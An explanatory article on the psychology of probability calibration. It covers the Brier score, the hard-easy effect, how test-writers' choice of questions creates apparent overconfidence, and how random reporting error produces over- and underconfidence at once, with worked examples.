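# Item Sampling, Apparent Overconfidence and Underconfidence, and the Elicitation of Calibrated Expert Estimates

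## What calibration is and how it is measured

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person gives to claims match how often those claims turn out to be true. When a well-calibrated person gives each of many claims a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are true. Calibration matters when people have to rely on an expert's judgment because there is no long record of past cases, such as when estimating the chance of a reactor accident, the cost of a new project, or the year AI systems will be able to do a given kind of work.

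Weather forecasters were the first to take up the question. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) traces it to W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, who proposed in 1906 that each forecast include a number showing the forecaster's confidence in it. Cooke checked 1,951 predictions and found that those he had marked as almost certain came true 98.5% of the time, and those marked as doubtful 78.7%. Psychologists began laboratory work in the late 1950s. Much of it came to use quizzes in which people answer general-knowledge questions and state how sure they are of each answer, and the experimenter compares their confidence with how often they were right. Participants were usually too sure of themselves, but on easy quizzes they were often not sure enough. Psychologists have argued ever since about how much of either result comes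 from the people and how much from the questions and the scoring.

Judging whether someone is well calibrated requires many answers. A person who gives 70% to a claim that proves false has not necessarily misjudged anything, since about 30% of the claims to which a well-calibrated person gives 70% should be false.

### A worked example

Suppose a person answers 20 questions, each with two possible answers. For each question the person picks the answer that seems more likely and then states a confidence between 50% (a pure guess) and 100% (certainty). The results, invented here to keep the arithmetic simple, are these:

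| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Number correct | Proportion correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 70% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 100% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Mean: 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% |

The over/underconfidence score is the mean stated confidence minus the proportion of correct answers. Here it is 80% − 70%, or +10 percentage points. A positive score means overconfidence and a negative score means underconfidence. The proportion correct over the whole test, 70%, is called the hit rate, and it also measures how easy the test was.

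The score can hide miscalibration because errors in opposite directions cancel. Someone who gives 60% to half of their answers and 100% to the other half, and is right 80% of the time in each half, scores zero despite being badly calibrated. To detect this, researchers draw a calibration curve. They collect many stated probabilities for questions whose answers they know and sort them into ranges, such as 60% to 69%. They then plot the proportion correct in each range against the mean probability in that range. A perfectly calibrated person's points all lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the earlier example, the 60% point is on the diagonal, the 70% and 90% points are 10 percentage points below it, and the 100% point is 20 below.

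Real quiz data often look much like this. According to Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people are typically right on 60% of the answers they give with 70% confidence, and on about 75% of those they give with 90% confidence. Professional forecasters can do far better. In one set of more than 16,800 precipitation forecasts for the period just ahead, which the United States Weather Bureau collected in 1967 and 1968, the stated probability differed from the observed frequency by an average of only 3 percentage points.

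Good calibration alone does not make a set of probabilities useful. If the person in the example had said 70% for all 20 answers, calibration would have been perfect, but the probabilities would not have shown which answers were more likely to be right. The person would have shown no discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones. The person in the table shows some discrimination, because the ten answers at 90% or 100% were right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten at 60% or 70%.

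Twenty answers are far too few to judge calibration, since one lucky guess moves a point on this curve by 20 percentage points. Even a hundred may not be enough. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says 80% where 70% would be right, and 20% where 35% would be right. On a 100-question test, this person had as much as a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated. Most published curves therefore pool the answers of many people. Pooling makes the curve more stable but hides differences between individuals, and if everyone answers the same few questions, a handful of misleading ones can distort the result.

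### The Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the usual way to summarize a set of probabilities in one number. It is the average, over all the answers, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower scores are better. An answer given at 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and the person in the table scores 0.215.

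The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a person expects the best score by stating the probability actually held. Call that probability *p* and the stated one *r*. The expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last part does not depend on what the person states, and the squared difference is smallest when *r* equals *p*, so people minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Other rules that look just as reasonable lack this property. If the penalty were the unsquared gap, a person who believed an answer was 70% likely to be right would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. Under the Brier score, the same person would expect 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

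In the early 1970s another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to split the score into three parts. For a test like the one above, with *h* for the hit rate, *r* for a level of stated confidence and *c* for the proportion correct at that level, the split is

Brier score = *h*(1 − *h*) + average of (*r* − *c*)² − average of (*c* − *h*)²,

where each average runs over all the answers. The first term depends only on how many answers were right. When the forecasts all concern one repeated event, such as rain, it is a base-rate term instead: it depends on how often it rained, which no forecaster controls. The middle term measures calibration, as the average squared distance of the points from the diagonal, and zero is best. The last term measures discrimination. It grows as the proportions correct at different confidence levels spread apart, and because it counts in the person's favour, the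 formula subtracts it.

For the table, the sum is 0.21 + 0.015 − 0.010 = 0.215. The person who said 70% every time would have scored 0.21, which is slightly better, because the calibration term (0.015) is larger than the discrimination term (0.010). Saying 60% for the ten weaker answers and 80% for the ten stronger ones would have lowered the score to 0.20. Squaring removes the sign of each error, so neither the Brier score nor its calibration term shows whether someone is overconfident or underconfident. The simple difference between confidence and hit rate keeps its sign, so it shows which one applies.

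### Half-range, full-range and interval questions

The example used the half-range format, in which a person picks one of two answers and states a confidence from 50% to 100%. McKenzie (1997), in *Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence*, illustrates this format with a question common in this literature, whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. In the full-range format, the experimenter picks one of the answers, and the person states the probability, from 0% to 100%, that it is true.

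Overconfidence looks different in the full-range format, where an overconfident person states probabilities that are too high above 50% and too low below it. These errors tend to cancel in the mean stated probability minus the proportion of true claims, so that difference shows a lean toward one outcome rather than overconfidence. Eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain or snow in 1951 that were too high across most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect hedging, since the public is more forgiving when predicted rain doesn't fall than when unpredicted rain does. A later set of 4,138 precipitation forecasts showed overconfidence about both rain and dry weather, with probabilities too high at the top of the scale and too low at the bottom. To get a hit rate from full-range answers, researchers treat any probability above 50% as a choice of that answer and any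 below 50% as a choice of the other, and they count half of the answers at exactly 50% as correct.

For a quantity, such as a distance or a completion date, the experimenter can ask for an interval estimate, which is a range that the person believes contains the true value with a stated probability. Experimenters often ask for the two endpoints separately. The person names a value so low that they think there is only a 10% chance the truth lies below it, and another so high that they think there is only a 10% chance the truth lies above it. The two values bound an 80% interval. Someone who gives many such intervals is well calibrated if about 80% of them contain the true value. Experimenters can also turn any question about a quantity into a claim that is either true or false. For example, they can ask how likely it is that Brazil's population exceeds 85 million instead of asking for the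 population itself.

### Three meanings of overconfidence

Researchers have used "overconfidence" to mean three different things, which Moore and Healy distinguished in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). A student shows overestimation if she thinks she got five questions out of ten right but got three. She shows overplacement if she believes her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's belief is accurate, and it usually appears as intervals that are too narrow. People's 90% intervals contain the truth less than half the time.

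The distinction matters in practice because the errors do not always occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others.

Researchers cannot separate overestimation from overprecision by measuring confidence in single two-choice answers. Someone who is 95% sure that absinthe is a precious stone, not a liqueur, overestimates the chance of having answered correctly and is also too certain of a belief, and the 95% reflects both errors. Separating them would require a case where they differ, such as a person who is too sure of having done badly. This can happen on a ten-question quiz, where a student may be certain of having scored exactly three when the true score is six, which combines overprecision with underestimation. A single two-choice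 question doesn't allow this, because anyone convinced that "precious stone" is wrong would have chosen "liqueur". By Moore and Healy's count, about 74% of the studies of overestimation measured confidence answer by answer. One remedy is to ask people how many questions they got right in the whole set.

### The hard-easy effect

In 1977 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published a finding that became the field's central puzzle. As Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) summarise it in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, people answering half-range general-knowledge questions were overconfident on sets with a hit rate below roughly 75% and underconfident on sets with a higher hit rate. This result soon became known as the hard-easy effect.

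Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a series of experiments on how over- and underconfidence vary with difficulty. In the hardest tasks, people guessed whether a European or an Asian child had drawn a sketch, or whether a stock would be up or down three weeks after its chart ended. They were right 53% of the time about the sketches and 47% about the stocks, which is close to chance, and their answers were no more accurate when they felt sure than when they did not. On general-knowledge questions, the errors ranged from underconfidence to overconfidence. Among 50 doctoral students in psychology, the most knowledgeable were clearly underconfident on the easiest questions, and the least knowledgeable were clearly overconfident on the hardest.

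The experimenters had sorted those questions into groups after one long mixed test, and the sorting or the mixture might have produced the pattern. So they gave 50 hard questions to 48 new people and 50 easy ones to 45 others. The curves were essentially the same as before. Expertise in the subject did not improve calibration when the questions were equally difficult. Psychology graduate students got 76% right on both psychology and general-knowledge questions, and were no better calibrated in their own field.

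Across 16 such experiments, the hit rate ranged from 43% to 92%, while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People were more confident when the questions were easier (the correlation was 0.91), but their confidence rose much less than their accuracy. Part of this pattern is due to the scale. The half-range format only allows confidence between 50% and 100%, so the over/underconfidence score can't be negative when the hit rate is 50% or positive when it is 100%.

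In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave the same people easy and hard questions. The 500 questions asked which of two places had more inhabitants, which of two cities was farther from a third, or which of two events came first. The experimenters set the difficulty in advance, because sorting questions by how well people answer them exaggerates the effect of difficulty. They counted a question as easy if the ratio between the two numbers being compared, such as two populations, was large. Twelve people without training in probability judgment averaged 74.1% confidence and 68.4% correct, so they were overconfident by nearly 6 percentage points. Only one of the 12 was underconfident overall, but 10 were underconfident on the easy half of the questions.

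Eight researchers and assistants who knew the literature on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, took the same test. All eight were underconfident, with average confidence of 68.2% and 75.0% of answers correct. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that the untrained group would have been neither over- nor underconfident on a test where they got about 78% right, and the researchers on a much harder test where they got about 58% right. Their earlier estimate for the people in the 1977 study was near 80%. They concluded that comparing the calibration of two groups requires taking the test's difficulty into account. With the same knowledge, most of the untrained group would have appeared underconfident if tested only on the easy questions and overconfident if tested only on the hard ones.

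## How the choice of questions creates overconfidence and underconfidence

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had shown that the same people could look underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, but they had not explained why. One explanation is the way the questions were chosen. A quiz contains only a tiny fraction of the questions someone could ask about a subject, and its author decides which ones to include. In the early 1990s, several psychologists argued that this choice had produced much of the overconfidence in earlier experiments. They drew on the work of Egon Brunswik, a perception researcher who had criticized how his colleagues chose their experimental tasks.

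### Representative design

Psychologists usually vary a few conditions in an experiment and hold everything else constant. In one classic test, observers judge the lengths of lines that are all the same distance away. A longer line then always casts a longer image on the retina, so the experimenter cannot tell whether observers are responding to the line or to the image. In ordinary life, larger objects often cast smaller images because they are farther away, as a distant house can compared with a cup on the table. The experimenter could distinguish the effects of line length and image length by combining every line length with every distance, but some of those combinations would be rare or impossible outside the laboratory.

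Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, argued for a different method, which he called representative design. The experimenter defines the population of situations to which the results should apply, then draws a random sample from it. Brunswik had tried this at Berkeley in the 1940s. Over four weeks, an experimenter periodically followed a student through her daily routine, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The experimenter then measured the object and its distance. The 180 situations sampled this way gave Brunswik grounds for applying the results to the student's everyday surroundings and not just to a laboratory.

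Brunswik accused his colleagues of a double standard. They chose participants carefully so that their results would hold for other people, but assumed the results would also hold for other tasks without taking such care over the tasks they chose. Most of them ignored or rejected the criticism, and Brunswik admitted that his own method was very hard to carry out. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage report in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* that he also conceded that his Berkeley study had no precisely defined population of situations, because what people look at depends partly on their interests and on what they are trying to do.

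Some evidence suggests that artificial tasks change how people make judgments. In a 1978 experiment that Dhami and colleagues review, seven livestock experts rated the breeding quality of pigs. Their ratings seemed to depend on nine to eleven traits when they read 64 invented descriptions, but on fewer than three when they saw photographs of eight real pigs. Part of this difference may be statistical, because eight pigs are too few to reveal the separate influence of eleven traits. Other comparisons of this kind gave mixed results. In Dhami and colleagues' review, the strongest evidence that the choice of tasks matters came from research on confidence and hindsight.

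### Probabilistic mental models

*Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) builds a theory of confidence on Brunswik's ideas. The theory is meant to cover quick answers to two-choice questions, not the results of long reflection. The main example is whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants.

A person first tries to answer from memory. Asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants, someone who recalls that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 and that Bonn has more than 290,000 answers "Bonn" with 100% confidence. Simple logic can also settle a question. Asked whether the letter P on a car stands for Poland or Portugal, someone who knows that Polish cars carry PL can conclude that it stands for Portugal. Because memory sometimes fails, a few of these "certain" answers are wrong, which adds to overconfidence at the top of the confidence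 scale. Most general-knowledge questions require more than memory and simple logic. In one study of how people explained their answers, the researchers estimated that these two methods accounted for only about 19% of answers.

When people can't recall the answer, they treat the two cities as members of a reference class, such as all cities in Germany. A reference class is the defined set of objects or events from which someone could draw questions. Within it, people look for a cue, a fact that tends to go with a large population. Possible cues include whether a city has a football team in the Bundesliga (Germany's top league), is a state capital, lies in the industrial Ruhr or in rural Bavaria, or has a short licence-plate code, and whether the person has heard of it.

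A cue's validity is how often it points to the right answer among the cases in the reference class where a person can use it. Gigerenzer and colleagues calculated the validity of the football-team cue for West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Across all pairs in which only one city had a Bundesliga team in the 1988–89 season, that city was larger 91% of the time, so the cue's validity was .91.

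The person tries the cues in order, starting with the one they believe to be most valid. A cue helps only if the person knows that one city has the feature and the other lacks it. None of the five cues above helps with Heidelberg and Bonn. Neither city had a Bundesliga team, for example. But Bonn was then the capital of West Germany, and the person might try that fact next.

The person picks the city favoured by the first cue that helps and gives that cue's validity as their confidence. For the football-team cue, this would be 91%. Confidence in Bonn would be much lower, because West Germans knew that their capital was not a large city like London or Paris. If no cue helps, the person guesses and says 50%.

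Assuming that people stop at one cue is a strong simplification. Gigerenzer and colleagues thought it reasonable for long quizzes, where people have little time for each question. They also pointed to an experiment by Koriat and colleagues, in which people who had to list every reason for and against each answer came up with only about three.

The theory also assumes that people who have had repeated experience with a reference class know roughly how valid its cues are, at least on average across a group. Gigerenzer and colleagues called this assumption bold, and supported it with memory research in which people kept track of how often things happened with very little attention or effort. They expected it to fail in some circumstances, since people whose experience covers an atypical part of the class may learn the wrong frequencies, and frequencies that were once correct can mislead after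 the world has changed.

If the theory is right, people can look overconfident either because they overrate their cues or because the test contains too many questions on which good cues point to the wrong answer. A random sample of questions separates these explanations, because people who overrate their cues should still be overconfident on it.

### How selection changes the score

Suppose a cue applies to 100 pairs of cities and points to the larger city in 80 of them. The other 20 are exceptions. A judge who has learned this frequency follows the cue every time and always reports 80% confidence. Three people each write a test using 50 of the pairs. The first draws the pairs at random, the second wants a challenging test and includes all 20 exceptions, and the third prefers straightforward questions and includes only five exceptions.

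| Test | Exceptions | Ordinary pairs | Mean confidence | Hit rate | Over/underconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 (on average) | 40 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Challenging | 20 | 30 | 80% | 60% | +20 |
| Straightforward | 5 | 45 | 80% | 90% | −10 |

The judge holds the same beliefs on all three tests and is right about the cue, but looks well calibrated on one, badly overconfident on another and underconfident on the third. The score is the share of exceptions in the test minus their share among all 100 pairs. For the challenging test, the score is 40% − 20% = +20 percentage points.

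Even when questions are drawn at random, the score can differ from zero. A random set of 50 questions will usually contain 6 to 14 exceptions, which can move the score by up to 8 points in either direction. These errors average out over many random tests, but the error from a test-writer's preference for exceptions remains however many tests that person writes.

Dhami and colleagues give the example of someone who compares the populations of American cities using only one cue, whether a city has one of the world's 50 busiest airports. Among the 50 largest American cities, this cue is right only 60% of the time. It wrongly favours Atlanta over Baltimore, for instance, which had more inhabitants. Even people who know exactly how weak the cue is will appear overconfident if the experimenter favours pairs like this one, and underconfident if the experimenter favours pairs that the cue gets right.

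### The two experiments of 1991

Gigerenzer and colleagues tested their theory on students at the University of Konstanz before German reunification. Their reference class was the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They drew 25 of these at random and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. This question set was representative, meaning that it was drawn at random from a defined reference class.

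For comparison they used a selected question set, meaning one put together in any other way. It had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first and whether the zipper dates from before or after 1920. Eighty students answered both sets in the half-range format, half starting with the cities and half with general knowledge.

A second experiment repeated the comparison with 97 new students, the same general-knowledge questions and 210 pairs from a new random sample of 21 cities.

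| Experiment | Question set | Mean confidence | Hit rate | Over/underconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected | 66.7% | 52.9% | +13.8 |
| 1 | Representative | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| 2 | Selected | 71.6% | 56.2% | +15.4 |
| 2 | Representative | 78.1% | 75.3% | +2.8 |

In the first experiment, overconfidence was large on the selected set and nearly zero on the representative set, which asked about cities. The difference arose because students' hit rate was about 19 percentage points higher for the cities, while their mean confidence was only about 4 points higher. When students said they were 100% sure, they were right 72.4% of the time on the selected set and 90.8% of the time on the cities. Even on the cities, students were somewhat too sure of their most confident answers and not sure enough of the ones they regarded as little better than guesses, but these errors nearly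 cancelled out in the average.

Gigerenzer and colleagues also tried two standard remedies for overconfidence. They warned half of the students that people tend to overestimate their knowledge, and promised half of them a prize of 20 marks or a bottle of champagne for the best performance. The warning had no detectable effect on confidence. The prize made students who had received no warning slightly more confident but no more accurate. Changing the questions had a much larger effect than either remedy.

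Three hundred questions about 25 cities provide less information than 300 independent questions would. Each city appeared in 24 questions, so one city with a surprising population could affect many answers. The new sample of cities in the second experiment was therefore a useful check. Gigerenzer and colleagues also explained calibration to the students, in writing and aloud, to try to rule out a misunderstanding about the scale.

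The difference between the two sets was about as large as before, but a little overconfidence remained on the city questions. On the selected set, 92 of the 97 students were overconfident. On the cities, 60 were overconfident and 37 were underconfident. About half of the students could use the whole scale from 0% to 100%, and their score on the cities was +3.7 with a standard error of 1.2. Chance differences between students are unlikely to explain a score that high, though the particular 21 cities drawn might.

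The two sets differed in subject matter and difficulty as well as in how the questions were chosen. Gigerenzer and colleagues partly addressed this problem by selecting city questions as hard as the general-knowledge ones, but critics still argued that representative sets were merely easier.

Neither experiment used a set of questions chosen to be easy, so the results support the theory's account of overconfidence more directly than its account of underconfidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues acknowledged that they could not explain one case of underconfidence. In 1988 the psychologist Gideon Keren had found considerable underconfidence when people made judgments about rings with large gaps in them, a visual task that did not test general knowledge.

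### How exceptions get into a test

Test-writers can overuse exceptions unintentionally. Juslin and colleagues point out that quiz-writers want to test knowledge and are drawn to surprising facts, which are often surprising because an otherwise reliable cue fails. A quiz-writer may well ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, but is unlikely to ask the same about Berlin and Rome. In a 1977 study by Fischhoff and colleagues, only 4.8% of people knew that three quarters of the world's cacao came from Africa and not from South America. When Gigerenzer and colleagues looked at earlier research on confidence in general knowledge, they found no study in which questions were drawn at random from a defined reference class.

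Fischhoff and colleagues considered whether deceptive questions explained their results and concluded that they did not. People also gave extremely overconfident answers to questions that were not deceptive, though much less often. Gigerenzer and colleagues replied that removing a few notorious questions does not make the rest representative. Their argument depends on whether cues fail more often across the whole test than in the reference class.

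The Konstanz experiments could not show how this kind of selection arises, because the researchers had taken their general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. Peter Juslin, a psychologist at Uppsala University in Sweden, studied the selection itself in an experiment published in 1994. He had people pick questions informally, much as a researcher putting together a quiz would, and compared these with questions drawn at random. The informally picked questions produced overconfidence, while the overconfidence score on the random ones was close to zero, with a hit rate between 70% and 80%. The people picking the questions used their ordinary sense of what makes a good test question, so the experiment suggests that overconfidence can appear even when nobody deliberately looks for trick questions.

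Experimenters can also select exceptions by accident, and outside quizzes too. In 1980 the psychologist Robyn Dawes proposed that people are overconfident about their knowledge but not about what they see and hear. When he asked people to compare the areas of squares and circles, overconfidence was close to zero, as he expected. But when he played two tones and asked which was longer, people were almost perfectly calibrated if the second tone was longer and very overconfident if the first was.

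Gigerenzer and colleagues noted that people tend to hear the second of two tones as longer. Every pair with a longer first tone therefore pushed listeners toward the wrong answer, as the exceptions do in the example of the 100 city pairs. Gigerenzer and colleagues offered this explanation after the results were known, so it supports their theory less strongly than a successful prediction would. But it shows why test-writers need to know which cues people use before calling a set of questions neutral.

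### Confidence in single answers and in totals

Gigerenzer and colleagues also predicted that people would be overconfident about their individual answers to a typical quiz but would judge accurately how many they had got right. This prediction distinguishes their theory from the idea that people simply think too well of themselves.

They explained this with a story about two friends. One brings wine from his cellar, and the other tastes it and guesses the region. The owner sometimes picks an untypical bottle to test his friend. When the taster judges a single glass, he goes by its flavour and feels fairly sure. If someone asks how many bottles he will get right in the long run, he remembers the untypical ones and gives a lower figure.

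According to the theory, a question about Bonn makes people think about German cities, but a question about their total score makes them think about quizzes they have taken before. Most quizzes contain many exceptions, so people should estimate their score accurately on another typical quiz. They should underestimate their score on a representative set, which has fewer exceptions than they are used to. Gigerenzer and colleagues called the gap between people's confidence in single answers and their estimates of their total score the confidence-frequency effect.

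To test this, they asked the students after every 50 questions how many they had answered correctly. In the first experiment, the students underestimated their scores on the selected set by an average of only 1.2 answers out of 50. Individual students were less accurate than this average suggests, since 44 guessed too low and 35 too high. On the city questions, the students underestimated their scores by about nine answers, and 71 of the 80 guessed too low. One student got 40 of the first 50 city questions right and guessed 28.

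These figures imply that the average guess was about 25 for the selected set and 27 for the cities, while the true totals were about 26 and 36. The students seem to have expected to get roughly half of the answers right whatever the questions were, which would fit the idea that they relied on their experience of earlier quizzes. If so, their estimates for the selected set were accurate mostly for reasons other than noticing how hard the questions were. Students in the second experiment distinguished the sets better, with average estimates of 52% for the selected set and 63.5% for the cities. They actually got 56.2% and 75.3% right, so they still underestimated themselves more on the cities.

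At the end of the second experiment, 67 of the 97 students estimated that some of the answers they had given with 100% confidence were wrong. In interviews, most explained that they had been certain of each answer, but knew that a few would turn out to be mistaken and could not tell which ones.

Gigerenzer and colleagues considered whether people might use the two scales differently, giving higher numbers for confidence than for totals even when they feel equally sure. In the second experiment, they asked some students to estimate how many answers they had got right after every 10, 5 or 2 answers instead of every 50. If scale use explained the gap between mean confidence and the estimated hit rate, the gap should have stayed the same. Instead, it shrank from 18.9 percentage points with 50 answers to 6.9 with two on the selected set, and from 15.7 to 3.3 on the cities. After only two answers,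 people can still remember how sure they felt and use that to estimate the total.

Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, concluded that overconfidence disappears when researchers compare estimated totals of correct answers with actual totals. This was true of the selected sets, but on the representative sets students substantially underestimated their totals. Estimates of totals can therefore be just as wrong as confidence in single answers when a test differs from the ones people are used to. The results do count against general self-flattery as an explanation, because people who always overrate their knowledge should also overestimate their totals, and most of these students did not.

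### Choosing the reference class

Random sampling makes a set of questions representative only of the class from which the researcher draws it, and people may have learned their cues from a different class. Gigerenzer and colleagues drew from cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, but they could easily have set the minimum higher. In *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, Hoffrage and Hertwig show that raising it to 300,000 reduces the class from 65 cities to 16. Among these larger cities, the validity of the football-team cue falls from about 90% to 65%, and the validity of having a station on the intercity rail network falls from 77% to zero. Hoffrage helped design the 1991 experiments, and he and Hertwig write that the researchers did not know about this problem at the time.

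Changing the reference class can also create overconfidence. In a study Hoffrage reported in 1995, Austrian students at the University of Salzburg compared the populations of American cities. Ten students who received random pairs of cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants had a mean confidence of 70.7% and a hit rate of 72.3%, for a score of −1.6. Another ten who received random pairs of cities with more than 400,000 inhabitants had a mean confidence of 73.6% and a hit rate of 61.5%, for a score of +12.1. These groups were small, but four other groups, for whom Hoffrage controlled how the cities were paired, showed much the same difference.

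The students' familiarity with the cities helps to explain the result. Better-known American cities tend to be larger, so an Austrian who has heard of only one city in a pair can reasonably guess that it is the larger one. This cue was right 77.4% of the time among cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants, but only 69.3% of the time among those with more than 400,000. The students had heard of a larger share of the cities in the second group and were more confident about them, even though the cue was less reliable there.

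Both groups of ten had answered questions drawn at random, yet only one was overconfident. To run a fair test, a researcher therefore has to find out which reference class people have in mind and sample from it properly. Gigerenzer and colleagues thought the class was fairly clear for German cities, but they left the general question open. Without an independent way to identify the class, a supporter of the theory could explain away overconfidence on almost any random set by arguing that the researcher had sampled from the wrong class.

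## How random error produces both patterns at once

A person can know exactly how reliable each cue is, answer a representative set of questions, and still look miscalibrated, because stated probabilities contain random error. Someone who says 70% today may say 80% to the same question next week. Different facts may come to mind, or a feeling of being fairly sure may not correspond to an exact number. In a large sample, errors that go up as often as down tend to cancel in the average of all the answers, but often not within the smaller groups into which researchers sort the answers.

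### Sorting the same judgments in two ways

By the early 1990s, two lines of research had reached opposite conclusions about confidence. In research on how people revise their opinions, experimenters gave people evidence and compared their stated probabilities with the correct ones. For example, an experimenter might draw chips from one of two bags, one 70% red and the other 30% red, putting each chip back after drawing it. If eight of twelve draws are red, the probability that they came from the mostly red bag is about 97%. People generally gave probabilities too close to 50%, which is a form of underconfidence. Calibration research generally found overconfidence, with people giving probabilities that were too extreme.

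Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, traced much of this conflict to a difference in analysis. Researchers studying opinion revision grouped judgments by the correct probability and averaged people's estimates, while calibration researchers grouped judgments by the estimate and calculated how often people were right. When Erev and colleagues reanalyzed three studies, they could get either result from the same data by changing the method. They then reproduced both results with a model in which every report is a true judgment disturbed by random error.

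In an invented example, a person answers a long series of half-range questions. The person's knowledge justifies a confidence of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100%, all equally often. These underlying judgments are perfectly calibrated, so answers that deserve 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But random error raises or lowers each report by 10 points, with equal chance. Because the scale stops at 50% and 100%, a report that would have been 40% becomes 50%, and one that would have been 110% becomes 100%.

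| Probability | Mean report when this is the true probability | Proportion correct when this is the report |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |

In the bottom row, when an answer is certain to be right, the person says 90% half of the time and 100% the other half, for a mean of 95%. The person therefore looks underconfident to a researcher who groups the answers by true probability. Grouping them by report instead makes the same person look overconfident. Answers reported at 100% are right only 95% of the time, because half of them have a true probability of 90% and half have a true probability of 100%.

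The labels switch at the low end of the half-range scale. Pure guesses get a mean report of 55%, which looks overconfident, and reports of 50% are right 55% of the time, which looks underconfident. The errors at the two ends cancel, so mean confidence and the hit rate are both 75% and the over/underconfidence score is zero. On a full-range scale from 0% to 100%, the same noise would make reports at both ends look too moderate when grouped by true probability and too extreme when grouped by report.

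Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, state the model in a general form:

*R* = *g*(*X*, *E*).

Here *R* is the reported probability, *X* is the person's underlying confidence and *E* is random error. The function *g* turns confidence into a number, with higher confidence giving a higher number. Error can enter both when people search their memory and when they choose a number. Underlying confidence also varies from one question to the next, but Ariely and colleagues attribute that variation to the choice of questions, not to memory. They hold that error adds to apparent overconfidence but leave open whether it accounts for all of it.

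### The ends of the scale

Noise can also produce the hard-easy effect, which concerns whole sets of questions instead of points on one curve. Juslin and colleagues argue that researchers had paid too little attention to several statistical causes of this effect and often confused them with one another. One is that errors at the end of a scale can go in only one direction.

Suppose the person from the last example takes three tests, with the same reporting errors as before. Every answer is a guess on the hard test, deserves 75% confidence on the medium test, and deserves full confidence on the easy test.

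| Test | Hit rate | Mean confidence | Over/underconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50% | 55% | +5 |
| Medium | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Easy | 100% | 95% | −5 |

The underlying judgments are perfect on all three tests, yet the scores show a hard-easy effect. Larger errors make the effect stronger. In the extreme case, a person picks numbers from the half-range scale at random, so mean confidence is 75%, the scale's midpoint, however hard the questions are. The score is then +25 on a test of pure guesses and −25 on a test of certainties, and it crosses zero at a hit rate of 75%. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1977 data, overconfidence also changed to underconfidence at a hit rate of about 75%.

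Juslin and colleagues estimated the size of real people's reporting errors by fitting a model to nearly 40,000 answers from their own laboratory. The model had one adjustable number, the variance of the reporting error, and it reproduced the calibration curve and the spread of confidence ratings to within about 3 percentage points. The best-fitting variance was 0.02, which corresponds to a typical error of about 14 percentage points. Errors of this size would by themselves produce a score of about +6 at a hit rate of 50% and −6 at a hit rate of 100%.

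The close fit does not prove that people make random errors when they choose a number. If some people habitually use the top of the scale and others the middle, their pooled answers can show a similar pattern even if each person is perfectly consistent.

### The hit rate on both axes

Researchers usually display the hard-easy effect by plotting the over/underconfidence score against the hit rate. But the score is mean confidence minus the hit rate, so the hit rate appears on both axes. Any luck that raises a person's hit rate lowers the score by the same amount. Juslin and colleagues call this problem linear dependency.

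The invented numbers below extend one of their examples. Four people take a test in two halves. Each has a mean confidence of 75% and would get 75% right in the long run, so none of them is overconfident or underconfident. By luck, each person's hit rate on each half is either 80% or 70%.

| Person | Mean confidence | First half: hit rate | First half: score | Second half: hit rate | Second half: score |
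|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 80% | −5 | 80% | −5 |
| B | 75% | 70% | +5 | 80% | −5 |
| C | 75% | 80% | −5 | 70% | +5 |
| D | 75% | 70% | +5 | 70% | +5 |

A researcher who looks only at the first half will find a perfect hard-easy effect, because A and C, who did well, look underconfident, while B and D look overconfident. The psychologist Joshua Klayman and his colleagues published a remedy in 1999, which is to measure difficulty on one half of the questions and the score on the other. If the researcher groups people by their hit rate on the first half but takes their scores from the second, A and C average zero, as do B and D, and the effect correctly disappears.

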